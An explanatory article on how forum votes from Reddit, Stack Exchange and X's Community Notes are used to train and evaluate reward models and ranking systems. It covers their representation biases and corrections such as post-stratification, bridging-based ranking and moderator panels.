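In the preference pair from the household subreddit, the preferred reply had a score of 35 and the comment about taking off shoes had 22. A reward model gives each reply a number, and training pushes the preferred reply's number above the other's. If *d* is the preferred reply's number minus the other's, the standard loss for the pair (the quantity that training reduces) is

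log(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

Suppose the model starts by giving 0.4 to the preferred reply and 0.9 to the shoe comment. Then *d* is −0.5 and the loss is about 0.97. If training changes the numbers to 1.2 and 0.2, *d* is 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The implied probability that the preferred reply wins, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), rises from 38% to 73%.

Because both replies come from the same discussion, this method avoids comparing a comment that 1,200 people read with one that 120 people read elsewhere. But one reply may have been posted earlier or appeared higher on the page than the other.

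The pair also doesn't record how much the scores differed. A win by 35 to 22 counts the same as a win by 3,500 to 22, which makes majorities look larger than they are. Suppose that in each of many discussions, 60 people choose between a blunt reply and a polite one, and each person has a 60% chance of preferring the polite one. Leaving out ties, the polite reply wins about 95% of the discussions. A reward model trained on the results learns that the polite reply is preferable with 95% probability. The 40% preference for blunt replies shrinks to 5% in the data, even if everyone votes and the voters perfectly represent the public.

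*VPO* (2024) describes a training method that keeps some of this information by using the two replies' scores to calculate a target probability for each pair, so a narrow win needn't count as a certain one. The method can't fully recover the 60–40 split on Reddit, because scores combine upvotes with downvotes and one reader can upvote both replies.

### Forum votes as a head start

Collecting comparisons from paid raters is expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested whether public websites could supply some of the comparisons. They first trained reward models on millions of pairs from three sites, then fine-tuned them on much smaller sets of comparisons for particular tasks.

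| Source | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with clearly more upvotes, with a bonus if the asker accepted it |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section as it stood after an editor reverted suspected vandalism |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes, after the same post and earlier comments |

On Stack Exchange, an answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker accepted it. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes therefore tied with an unaccepted one with 7. Acceptance was worth more upvotes on popular answers, so an accepted answer with 31 upvotes tied with an unaccepted one with 63.

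The researchers took the Reddit pairs from subreddits they believed had the best data, including r/changemyview, r/AskHistorians and r/relationship_advice. They left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with the part of ETHICS that they later used for fine-tuning and testing. This kept the test fair, but the data still contained Reddit's views on personal conduct, since r/relationship_advice has plenty of them.

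With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, the head start clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it helped less with 5,000. A developer who can collect several thousand comparisons from the right people therefore has less to gain from a forum's votes. The tests covered summaries, common-sense completions and the ETHICS questions, so they don't show how much of Reddit's norms remained after fine-tuning.

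One result suggests that learning a forum's preferences can interfere with learning a later task. Training on forum scores before fine-tuning helped more when Askell and colleagues labeled the higher-scoring text in each pair "good" and the other "bad" than when they trained the model to rank the two. The labels raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning with 500 comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model trained on a forum's ranking has to unlearn it when a later task ranks things differently.

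They checked this with an artificial task in which models learned an arbitrary ranking of symbols. Some models had first learned a scrambled version of the ranking, and the more scrambled it was, the more slowly they learned the correct one. Beyond a certain point, they did worse than a model that had not learned any ranking beforehand. A forum whose norms are far from those of the reference population could have the same effect, although they did not test this. The good-or-bad labels also have a drawback. The shoe comment would be labeled "bad" because another reply scored 35, even though two-thirds of the people who voted on the shoe comment upvoted it.

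### Correcting for time in Stanford Human Preferences

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment counts as preferred only if it received more votes than the other comment in its pair and had not been visible for longer.

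If the reply that scored 35 appeared two hours after the shoe comment, the pair stays in the dataset, because the reply won despite having less time to collect votes. If it appeared two hours earlier, the pair is dropped, because its lead might only reflect the extra time. This correction is sensible and easy to apply, but it doesn't account for a lucky first vote, a reply that won because it was funny, or voters who differ from the people a model will serve.

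Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models on four of its subreddits, which cover academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, and scored them with SteamSHP, a related preference model. A preference model trained on the same kind of votes as the models it scores will tend to reward them for matching Reddit users' tastes. An auditor should ask for a second evaluation by people from the reference population.

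### Why WorldPM uses Stack Exchange

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, studied whether reward models keep improving with more votes, as language models do with more text. To choose a forum, they first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested how often each version picked the better of two answers. In the table, guessing would score 50%. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

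| Source of votes | Choices of Chatbot Arena users | Objectively correct answers | Judgments made mainly by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% |

Stack Exchange also came first on the other two benchmarks, so the researchers used it for the full experiment, with 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. The model trained on Reddit predicted the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors only a little better than chance. The experiment doesn't explain why Stack Exchange did better, but the site's focus on usefulness may have helped.

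The researchers chose the forum that did best on these tests, and so chose to match the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors and of GPT-4. That may be reasonable for a general assistant, but Reddit's votes could be the better source for a chatbot that moderates a support group, despite their lower scores.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the topic matters by training models only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site, only on its programming site, or on all its other sites. These models predicted between 62.7% and 63.3% of Chatbot Arena choices. The researchers concluded that human preferences are "domain-agnostic", meaning that they carry over from one subject to another. The evidence supports this for people who use the same network and follow similar voting guidance, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere share their preferences.

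Even if a reward model trained on one forum's preferences predicts another's well, that is weak evidence that the preferences are universal. Suppose that in 90% of pairs one answer is plainly more accurate or complete, and everyone prefers it. In the other 10%, the preference depends on manners, and the two forums disagree on every pair. A model that perfectly learned the first forum's preferences would still predict 90% of the second's. To find the disagreement about manners, an auditor has to test those pairs separately.

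The larger experiment is also evidence against a universal preference. With more votes, the models got better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest also got better at recognizing correct ones. They didn't get better at predicting the subjective choices of Chatbot Arena's visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. Style is part of the reason, because the models came to rely less on length and formatting during training, while some of the judges still favored longer answers. But more votes didn't help even when the researchers controlled for both. They suspect that the forum's preferences conflict with the judges' in other ways, and they say they couldn't control for cultural tendencies.

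The votes are still useful to developers. The team built one reward model on top of WorldPM and another without it, then used each to train a chatbot. The chatbot trained with the WorldPM-based model scored higher on the company's own tests of creative writing (78.1 versus 73.5) and following instructions (66.2 versus 61.2). Votes cast mostly on programming and mathematics answers can therefore influence how a chatbot writes a story.

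### What KARMA's reward model teaches

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used Reddit's votes for almost the opposite purpose. They wanted chatbots to "read the room", which includes joking or replying sympathetically when appropriate, and they thought votes would capture this better than paid ratings. Their data covers about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities.

KARMA labels individual comments instead of using preference pairs. A comment is "rewarding" if its score is at least 40% of the score of its parent, the comment it replies to, and "non-rewarding" otherwise. This is meant to adjust for the size of a community, since replies in a busy subreddit usually have high-scoring parents. But it also makes a comment's label depend on how well someone else's comment scored. The shoe comment, with its score of 22, would be rewarding under a parent that scored 50, where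 it would need 20 points, but not under one that scored 60, where it would need 24. Taken literally, the rule would also label a comment with a score of −3 rewarding if its parent had −10.

The reward model, a small Llama model with a billion parameters, received each comment and its surrounding discussion but not the subreddit's name. It labeled 70.8% of unseen comments correctly, and its AUROC was 0.75, similar to the best results in *VASTU*. Scott and Roberts then used it to train six other models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kinds of replies that score highly.

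They did this under two conditions, with the same reward model in both. In one, the models replied to ordinary chatbot conversations and saw no Reddit text. In the other, they replied to Reddit threads. A change that appears with ordinary conversations can't come from reading Reddit during this training, so it must come from the reward model or the reinforcement learning itself. A change that appears only with Reddit threads probably comes from the threads.

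The table compares the six models before and after training. The humor score measures how well a model recognizes jokes, and the truthfulness score, from a test called TruthfulQA, measures how well it resists popular misconceptions. Higher scores are better on both tests. The truthfulness scores are not percentages.

| Model | Humor: before | Humor: ordinary chats | Humor: Reddit threads | Truthfulness: before | Truthfulness: ordinary chats | Truthfulness: Reddit threads |
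|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

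Every model got better at recognizing humor, but the largest gain was only 0.029. Truthfulness fell for all six models after training on ordinary chats, but the three Pythia models became more truthful by this measure after training on Reddit threads. The paper's abstract is therefore not quite right that factuality fell under every condition. All the models did slightly worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, under both conditions.

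Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward signal reduces accuracy, since the loss appeared in models that had not been trained on Reddit's text. They argue that reinforcement learning had not simply made the models forget things, because MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.01 with ordinary chats. That argument is fair, but a control would have been stronger, such as a second reward model trained on the same comments with shuffled labels. If truthfulness had fallen just as far with that model, the votes would not be the cause.

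The same comparison led Scott and Roberts to attribute racial bias to the reward model. On a test of whether models assign higher probability to stereotypes than to their opposites, training on ordinary chats reduced most kinds of bias. It reduced socioeconomic bias much more than training on Reddit threads did, which suggests that the threads were the main source of that bias. Racial bias, however, didn't improve without the threads. This result doesn't prove that racial bias came from Reddit's voters, because the reward model began as a Llama model and the experiment doesn't separate the associations it learned in pretraining from the effect of the votes.

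A reward model can predict votes more accurately without improving the models trained with it. When the researchers gave the reward model the subreddit's name and the time of posting, it predicted votes better, with an AUROC of 0.77. They then used it to train two small models. One of them, Falcon 1B, became more toxic than it was before any training, and both got slightly worse at recognizing humor. The researchers think the reward model relied on these details as shortcuts and learned less about what makes a reply suitable. What it had learned about particular subreddits was of little use, because a chatbot user's question doesn't come with a subreddit's name.

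All six trained models are small and dated, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current chatbots. An auditor could still reuse the two-condition design with votes from any site and with a larger model.

### Which groups reward models agree with

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) directly measured whose opinions seven openly available reward models reflect, which KARMA's tests of stereotypes and false beliefs did not do. One of its main datasets contains 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups by age, income, religion and other traits.

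Elle gave each reward model a survey question with one possible answer at a time and recorded the scores. The softmax formula turned these scores into shares that add up to 100%, as if the model were a population answering the survey. Agreement between a model and a group runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It is lower when more of one distribution would have to move, or move farther along the scale of answers, to match the other.

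Suppose a reward model scores answers to whether asking guests to take off their shoes is rude, giving 2 to "yes", 1 to "sometimes" and 0 to "no". Softmax turns these scores into 67%, 24% and 9%. If 35% of a group answers "yes", 30% "sometimes" and 35% "no", the model's agreement with the group is about 0.71. A second reward model that gives 4, 2 and 0 ranks the answers identically, but softmax turns its scores into 87%, 12% and 2%, and its agreement with the same group is only 0.57.

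Different reward models use different scales, so the level of agreement reflects the scale as much as the opinions. Elle found that the level depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. It is therefore more useful to compare groups within the same model. The rankings of groups were fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and relatively poorly with some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The rankings were less consistent for education than for age, income or party, so the finding on education is less certain.

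The scale of the reward scores may affect even these rankings. A reward model that gives all answers nearly the same score will look like an evenly divided population, so it will most closely match the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided. That could help explain why people with strong ideologies ranked low, regardless of what the models had learned about politics.

Elle also told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, for example by adding a short description of the person, but this hardly changed the results. Developers therefore can't count on a prompt to correct a reward model that represents a group badly.

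This evidence doesn't show that forum data caused any of these gaps, because Elle compared finished models that differed in their pretraining, their size and the preferences used to train them. The pattern also doesn't look much like Reddit's American users, who are disproportionately college graduates. This is only weak evidence against Reddit's influence, since nobody knows who casts its votes and other training data could have hidden the effect. To test the influence of forum data, an auditor could train one copy of a language model on forum votes and another on paid raters' choices between the same answers, then compare how the 60 groups rank. Repeating this with several random starting points would show how much the rankings vary by chance.

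*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models for stereotypes and found that leading models tended to avoid them for race and religion but to favor them for gender and profession. Across 24 of the models, a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, went with fewer stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). Wang and colleagues used RewardBench as one of their tests for choosing between forums, so choosing the forum with the best score wouldn't protect a developer against gender stereotypes.

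### Reddit Answers and votes that work through search

Votes can affect an answer even if no reward model learned from them. Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that Reddit introduced in December 2024, finds relevant posts and comments and summarizes them with quotations. If it favors comments with high scores, a change in votes could change its answers without anyone retraining the model.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited the feature in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. They used a language model to shorten posts from 20 subreddits about money, health, law, relationships and similar subjects into 10,000 search queries. They ran each query three times, about five hours apart, and collected the discussions the answers drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments.

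Two runs of the same query used an identical set of posts only 41.8% of the time for large subreddits and 24.6% for small ones. When the posts were the same, the answers were usually almost word for word the same. The variation therefore comes mainly from the search rather than the writing, and an auditor who runs each query once may mistake a chance result for a preference.

Goyal and colleagues compared comments within the same discussion to find out which ones the feature chose. The table shows how the odds of being chosen changed when a comment was one standard deviation higher on a given measure. The last column shows what this means for a comment that would otherwise have a 5% chance of being chosen.

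| Measure | Change in odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Score, ranked within the discussion | × 2.88 | 13.2% |
| Formal language | × 1.49 | 7.3% |
| First-person experience | × 0.79 | 4.0% |

The figure for score is adjusted for a comment's age, length and position among the replies, while the figures for language are adjusted only for length. A typical chosen comment outscored 91% of the others in its discussion and appeared 1.2 hours after the post. A typical comment that the feature passed over outscored 45% and appeared after 5.9 hours. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those chosen. The advantage early comments have in collecting votes thus carries over into the answers.

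Reddit's voters also tend to favor formal language and disfavor accounts of personal experience, which partly explains which comments Reddit Answers chooses. But among comments with similar scores, ages and positions, it was still less likely to choose those with more first-person experience. Voters slightly favored toxic comments, whereas Reddit Answers was less likely to choose a toxic comment than an equally visible milder one.

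These findings are associations, since the researchers couldn't change a comment's score and observe the effect. Comments that answer a question well may attract votes and also suit a search tool, even if the tool ignores votes. The main results held up in checks for this kind of hidden factor, but only Reddit can settle whether the votes themselves affect the answers. It could run the same queries on a copy of the site with the scores hidden or shuffled, and compare the answers.

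The writing stage removes more of the personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% in the answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which answered a sample of the same queries from web searches, also used these words far less than Reddit's users did, though more than Reddit Answers. A summary might turn "In my family in Osaka, we'd never wear shoes indoors" into "Remove your shoes indoors," which gives the same advice but no longer tells the reader whose norm it is.

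A typical answer also drew on posts from about seven subreddits, and fewer than a fifth of those posts came from the subreddit where the question originated. For questions from small subreddits, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. An answer to a question from r/auslegal, which covers Australian law, could therefore be based partly on posts upvoted by a much larger and perhaps mostly American audience. The study measured the communities' size but not their nationality, so this risk still needs to be checked.

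The audit covered only advice and support queries on Reddit's own tool. Other chatbots may depend much less on Reddit's votes in this way. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered the sample of queries, only 18 of their 4,932 citations were to Reddit. Both are older models, and a chatbot whose developer has licensed Reddit's data may behave differently. For any tool that searches a forum, an auditor should save the retrieved comments along with the answer, because the answer doesn't show which comments the tool left out.

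## Correcting the count: weighting, panels and agreement across groups

Votes from an unrepresentative group can bias a pretraining filter, a reward model or a search tool, so it makes sense to correct the votes before using them. Some methods change how much each existing vote counts. Others recruit more people to judge the same comments.

### Weighting voters to match a population

Post-stratification sorts voters into groups, finds the approval rate in each group, and averages those rates according to the groups' shares of the reference population. Take a comment that gets 80% of its votes from people under 30, of whom 70% approve. Only 30% of the older voters approve. Raw approval is

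0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

If half of the reference population is under 30, weighted approval is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

This calculation assumes that the people who voted are typical of their age group, and they may not be. If we include the people who didn't vote, perhaps only 60% of the young and 20% of the old approve of the comment. The correct figure is then 40%, and the raw figure is 22 points too high. Weighting removes the 12 points that come from having too many young voters, but not the other 10, which arise because voters in both age groups like the comment more than non-voters their age do.

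For any set of groups, let *s* be a group's share of the votes and *w* its share of the population. Let *v* be approval among the group's voters and *t* approval in the whole group. Then

raw approval − true approval = Σ(*s* − *w*)*v* + Σ*w*(*v* − *t*)

Weighting sets the first sum to zero and leaves the second unchanged. When the two have opposite signs, this can increase the total error. If true approval were 80% among the young and 44% among the old, the population's approval would be 62%, and the raw figure would be right by luck. Weighting would then introduce an error of 12 points.

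Dividing voters more finely, by gender or education as well as age, helps only if silent people resemble the voters in their own group. Oswald and colleagues found that such traits didn't significantly predict who lurked, which gives little reason to expect that resemblance. Finer groups also make the result less precise. If the comment has 60 votes, 48 from young people and 12 from older ones, each older vote has to count four times as much as a young one, and the result is about as noisy as 38 equal votes would be. With a few more divisions, some groups would have no votes to weight.

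An outside auditor can't get even this far on Reddit, because votes are anonymous. A survey might establish that 80% of a subreddit's voters are under 30, but the auditor also needs to know how each age group voted on the comment. Raw approval of 62% is possible whether every older voter approved or every one disapproved, so the weighted figure could be anywhere from 39% to 76%. Reddit could link each vote to an account, but it would still have to find out or guess the owner's age.

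### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking places an item higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the simplest form, which ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. *Bridging Systems* (2023) covers other versions, including one that favors items whose ratings don't split into two peaks.

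The social network X uses bridging for Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's program then fits this model to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + *i*(user) + *i*(note) + *f*(user) × *f*(note)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*(user) is how generous a rater tends to be, and *i*(note) is how helpful a note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The two *f* values place raters and notes on a single line. The ends of the line have no preset meaning. The program places raters who judge notes alike close together, and in practice the line roughly follows left and right in politics. The product of the two *f* values is positive and raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, and it lowers the rating when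 they are on opposite sides.

The program fits all these values together to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the *i* values as on the *f* values, which makes the program more likely to attribute one-sided praise to viewpoint than to helpfulness. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule that X shows a note if *i*(note) is above 0.4 and *f*(note) is between −0.5 and 0.5.

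A simplified version makes the effect easy to see. Set μ and *i*(user) to zero, ignore the penalty, and place every rater at either +1 or −1. One note has 80 raters at +1, of whom 90% find it helpful, and 20 at −1, of whom 10% do. The best fit needs *i* + *f* = 0.9 and *i* − *f* = 0.1, so *i* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.4. For a second note that 60% of both sides find helpful, *i* is 0.6 and *f* is 0. A simple average favors the first note, by 74% to 60%. The model favors the second, by 0.6 to 0.5. (These values aren't comparable with X's threshold of 0.4, because the real model also estimates μ.)

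In this simplified version, *i*(note) is the average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many raters each side has (here, 80 and 20). Post-stratification would give the same result for a population split evenly between the sides. Bridging doesn't need anyone's age or party, since it infers the sides from past ratings. But it gives both sides equal weight even if one is much larger. If the public were split 80 to 20, the first note would have 74% support, and the simple average across all raters would be the better estimate of public opinion. A developer who wants to know what most people think should therefore not use bridging.

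A note can also have a high average when the two sides disagree about it. In the simplified model, a note that is found helpful by everyone on one side and 30% of the other scores 0.65, ahead of the note that 60% of each side find helpful. Ranking notes by the lower of the two sides' approval rates would reverse their order.

X publishes every rating with an anonymous identifier for the rater, so outsiders can refit the model. Reddit publishes only scores, so someone who downloads its comments can't run the same calculation, though Reddit could.

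### What changed when X replaced majority voting

Until February 28, 2022, a note needed helpful ratings from at least 84% of its raters. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. A measure of how neatly raters split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors who were active in both periods showed the same pattern, so newcomers don't account for all of it, but other changes on the platform might.

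Whether the notes improved is less clear. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference could easily be chance. The paper's discussion associates the switch with more helpful notes, which is more than this test supports. Bridging also left more notes without a verdict than majority voting did.

Most notes still never appear. For *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had shown 10.85% of the notes with at least five ratings. The rate depends heavily on the subject.

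| Subject of the note | Share shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

A developer who trained only on bridged items would have many examples about fraud, on which nearly everyone agrees, and few about subjects where norms differ. The gaps can also affect readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

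Meta's version may have a similar problem. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) reports that the program has more than 1.4 million contributors on Facebook, Instagram and Threads but has produced just over 50,000 notes, about one for every 28 contributors. Meta releases less data than X, so outsiders can't tell how many notes failed for lack of agreement.

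### Who rates the notes

Bridging balances the sides among raters, but a minority of raters do most of the rating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings.

The most active raters were also the most partisan. Nudo and colleagues inferred each rater's politics from whether they supported or opposed notes that criticized Democratic and Republican accounts. Raters as a whole leaned very slightly towards the Democrats, while the most active tenth were more sharply divided and leaned towards the Republicans. The measure is imperfect because a rater who cared only about accuracy would look partisan if the notes on one party's posts were better.

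The researchers then reran X's program without the ten most active of its 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that had been visible, 4,587 (3%) no longer qualified. Some of the effect may come from losing a large number of ratings, whatever those raters' politics, but either way the outcome depends on a few people whom nobody chose as representatives.

Raters can only choose among the notes that get written, and those come from a narrow group too. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes aligned with their author's own political side. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote half of the visible notes in early May 2026.

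### People who never rate

One objection to bridging is that it can't represent people who don't take part, and the earlier example supports this. If young and older voters form the two sides, with approval of 70% and 30%, the simplified model gives the comment an *i* of 0.5, although 40% of the population approves, which is the same 10-point error that weighting left. Bridging stops the larger side from winning by numbers, but the raters on each side still stand in for everyone who resembles them.

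A shortage of raters can also keep good notes hidden, even when no rater is biased. Truong and colleagues tested X's program on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the program missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. With 20,000 notes and ratings spread as thinly and unevenly as they are on X, it missed more than 40% under every set of assumptions they tried. The penalty on large values is probably part of the reason, because it pulls a note's estimated helpfulness towards zero when the note has few ratings.

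This shortage affects small language communities most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, about half the overall figure. To check whether this explained the gap, they used the same arithmetic as post-stratification. They grouped notes by number of ratings, took the share of Greek notes shown in each group, and averaged those shares, weighting each group by its proportion of all notes. The Greek figure rose to 11.68%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 13.5%, so the rule for showing notes doesn't seem to treat Greek notes worse.

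The adjustment is only a diagnosis, though, and readers of Greek still see as few notes as before. Showing them more would require recruiting raters. The researchers also acknowledge that a note may collect more ratings because X has already shown it, which weakens the comparison.

### Views that only a minority holds

The second objection is that bridging may suppress a minority view that happens to be right. Whether it does depends largely on which label requires agreement. Suppose 95% of a small ethnic group find a comment insulting, compared with 30% of everyone else. If both groups must agree on a label, the comment can't be labeled "insulting", because most people outside the small group disagree, or "acceptable", because at most 5% of the small group would accept it. Either group can block a label, so the outcome depends on how the developer treats unlabeled comments by default. A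 developer who treats them all as acceptable has sided with the majority. Leaving them out of the training data would avoid that, but it would also teach the model nothing about them.

A group has even this veto only if the model can represent the group. X's model places raters on a single line, and members of an ethnic or religious minority may be scattered all along it, so their shared objection looks like noise. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, clearly improved predictions of ratings, while a third added little. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model wouldn't by itself get the most divisive of these notes published, because their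 estimated helpfulness stayed low. X would have to decide whether agreement across one divide is enough. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gave each rater 200 values instead of one and still found that pairs of raters tended to be either alike or opposed, so the two camps aren't merely a product of using one line.

Pressure on raters can hide minority views before any ranking takes place. In September 2022, X began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched the final outcome, and required new contributors to reach a certain score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the middle. Among the 1,202 raters they followed from before to after the change, the correlation between how well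 a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how the rater judged it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues read this as conformity, with minority raters voting for the expected winner. Bertani and colleagues found a similar decline in division after the switch to bridging and interpreted it as a sign of less partisan rating. (The scoring began only in the last month of their comparison, so it can't explain most of what they found.) Both explanations are consistent with ratings that depend less on viewpoint, because the data record what raters clicked, not what they privately thought. Asking a sample of raters for their opinions in confidence, with no effect on their standing, would help distinguish the two explanations.

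If the cause is conformity, the scoring is more at fault than the bridging formula, and X could change the scoring without changing the formula. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are after the model accounts for their viewpoint and generosity. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.1 would get 25 times the weight of one whose ratings differ by 0.5, even if the first rater always sides with the minority. This weighting predicted unseen ratings better than X's method did. It protects consistent dissenters, but it would also give equally consistent bigots the same influence.

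The objection is therefore partly right. A system that requires agreement will do little to help people whose view is justified but unpopular. But none of these studies shows that the suppressed views were correct, and they all concern fact-checking notes, so the results may not carry over to votes about manners.

### Sending disputed removals to a panel

Removals have a different problem, since a single moderator usually decides each one. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that picks out removals for a vote among several moderators. Its model takes a reported comment and a moderator's identity and predicts what that moderator would do. It learns from the moderation log, where each comment usually has only one decision. Repeating the prediction for every moderator gives an estimate of how the whole team would split.

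Venire recommends a panel when it predicts that neither decision would win the support of 70% of the team, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered. Panel members can't see earlier votes until they have cast their own, and the majority decides.

The researchers first simulated the system with 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. One randomly chosen rater made the initial decision. If the case went to a panel, a second rater gave an opinion, and a third broke any tie. The researchers counted how often the result matched the majority of all five. The best approach was to send a comment to a panel when the first decision differed from the predicted majority. This achieved nearly the full benefit of using panels for every comment, but used them for just over 30% of comments. Sending the comments that the model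 predicted would be most divisive did not improve consistency.

Adding moderators does little to match the majority view when opinion is almost evenly split, but it can often correct a decision that most moderators would reject. If 52% of moderators would remove a comment, one moderator matches the majority 52% of the time and a panel of three about 53%. If 80% would remove it and the first moderator has kept it, that decision goes against the majority, and two more independent votes will overturn it 64% of the time. Divisive cases may still justify a panel because they show a team where its rules are unclear.

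In a more realistic simulation, 34 Reddit users in the United States applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to real comments. Trained on only 3,280 comments, the model had to send about 60% of cases to panels to get nearly the full benefit. Six moderators from other subreddits then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. They started panels when they were unsure, and five also considered doing so when the model disagreed with them. One used a panel to guard against political bias after noticing a reluctance to remove comments by opponents. The study didn't test Venire in a working subreddit, where volunteers would have to find time for the extra votes, a concern moderators had raised in earlier interviews.

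Venire makes removals more consistent with what the moderating team would decide, which can increase representation bias. If 70% of moderators would remove a comment that most members would keep, a single moderator removes it 70% of the time and a panel of three removes it 78% of the time. One moderator suggested adding panelists from a related community, which would help if their views differed from the team's. Even when a panel's verdict isn't useful to an auditor, its votes are, because they show disagreement that can't be seen in a single moderator's removal. However, panel cases are a selected group, so their rate of disagreement is weak evidence about ordinary removals.

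### Asking people outside the forum

Weighting, bridging and Venire all rely on people who already take part. A survey of the reference population can reach some of those who don't. The auditor picks comments at random from the dataset and asks a random sample of the population to judge them without seeing the scores. In the age example, the votes show 62% approval and an accurate survey would show 40%, so the auditor would learn the full 22-point error without knowing who voted.

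A survey can also ask separately whether people find a comment funny and whether they think it is morally right. Upvotes can reflect either judgment, and weighting them can't show which. Surveys also make post-stratification practical because respondents can report their age and education, though people who refuse surveys may still differ from those who answer.

Few developers could survey the public about every comment, so the auditor has to extend the correction to the rest of the dataset. The auditor can train a model on some of the surveyed comments to predict the gap between votes and public approval from a comment's text, subreddit and score, then test it on the others. This is better than subtracting 22 points everywhere. If votes overstate approval of jokes by 35 points and of advice by 9, a flat subtraction leaves jokes 13 points too high and advice 13 points too low. The model will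 be least reliable for kinds of comment that the survey rarely included.

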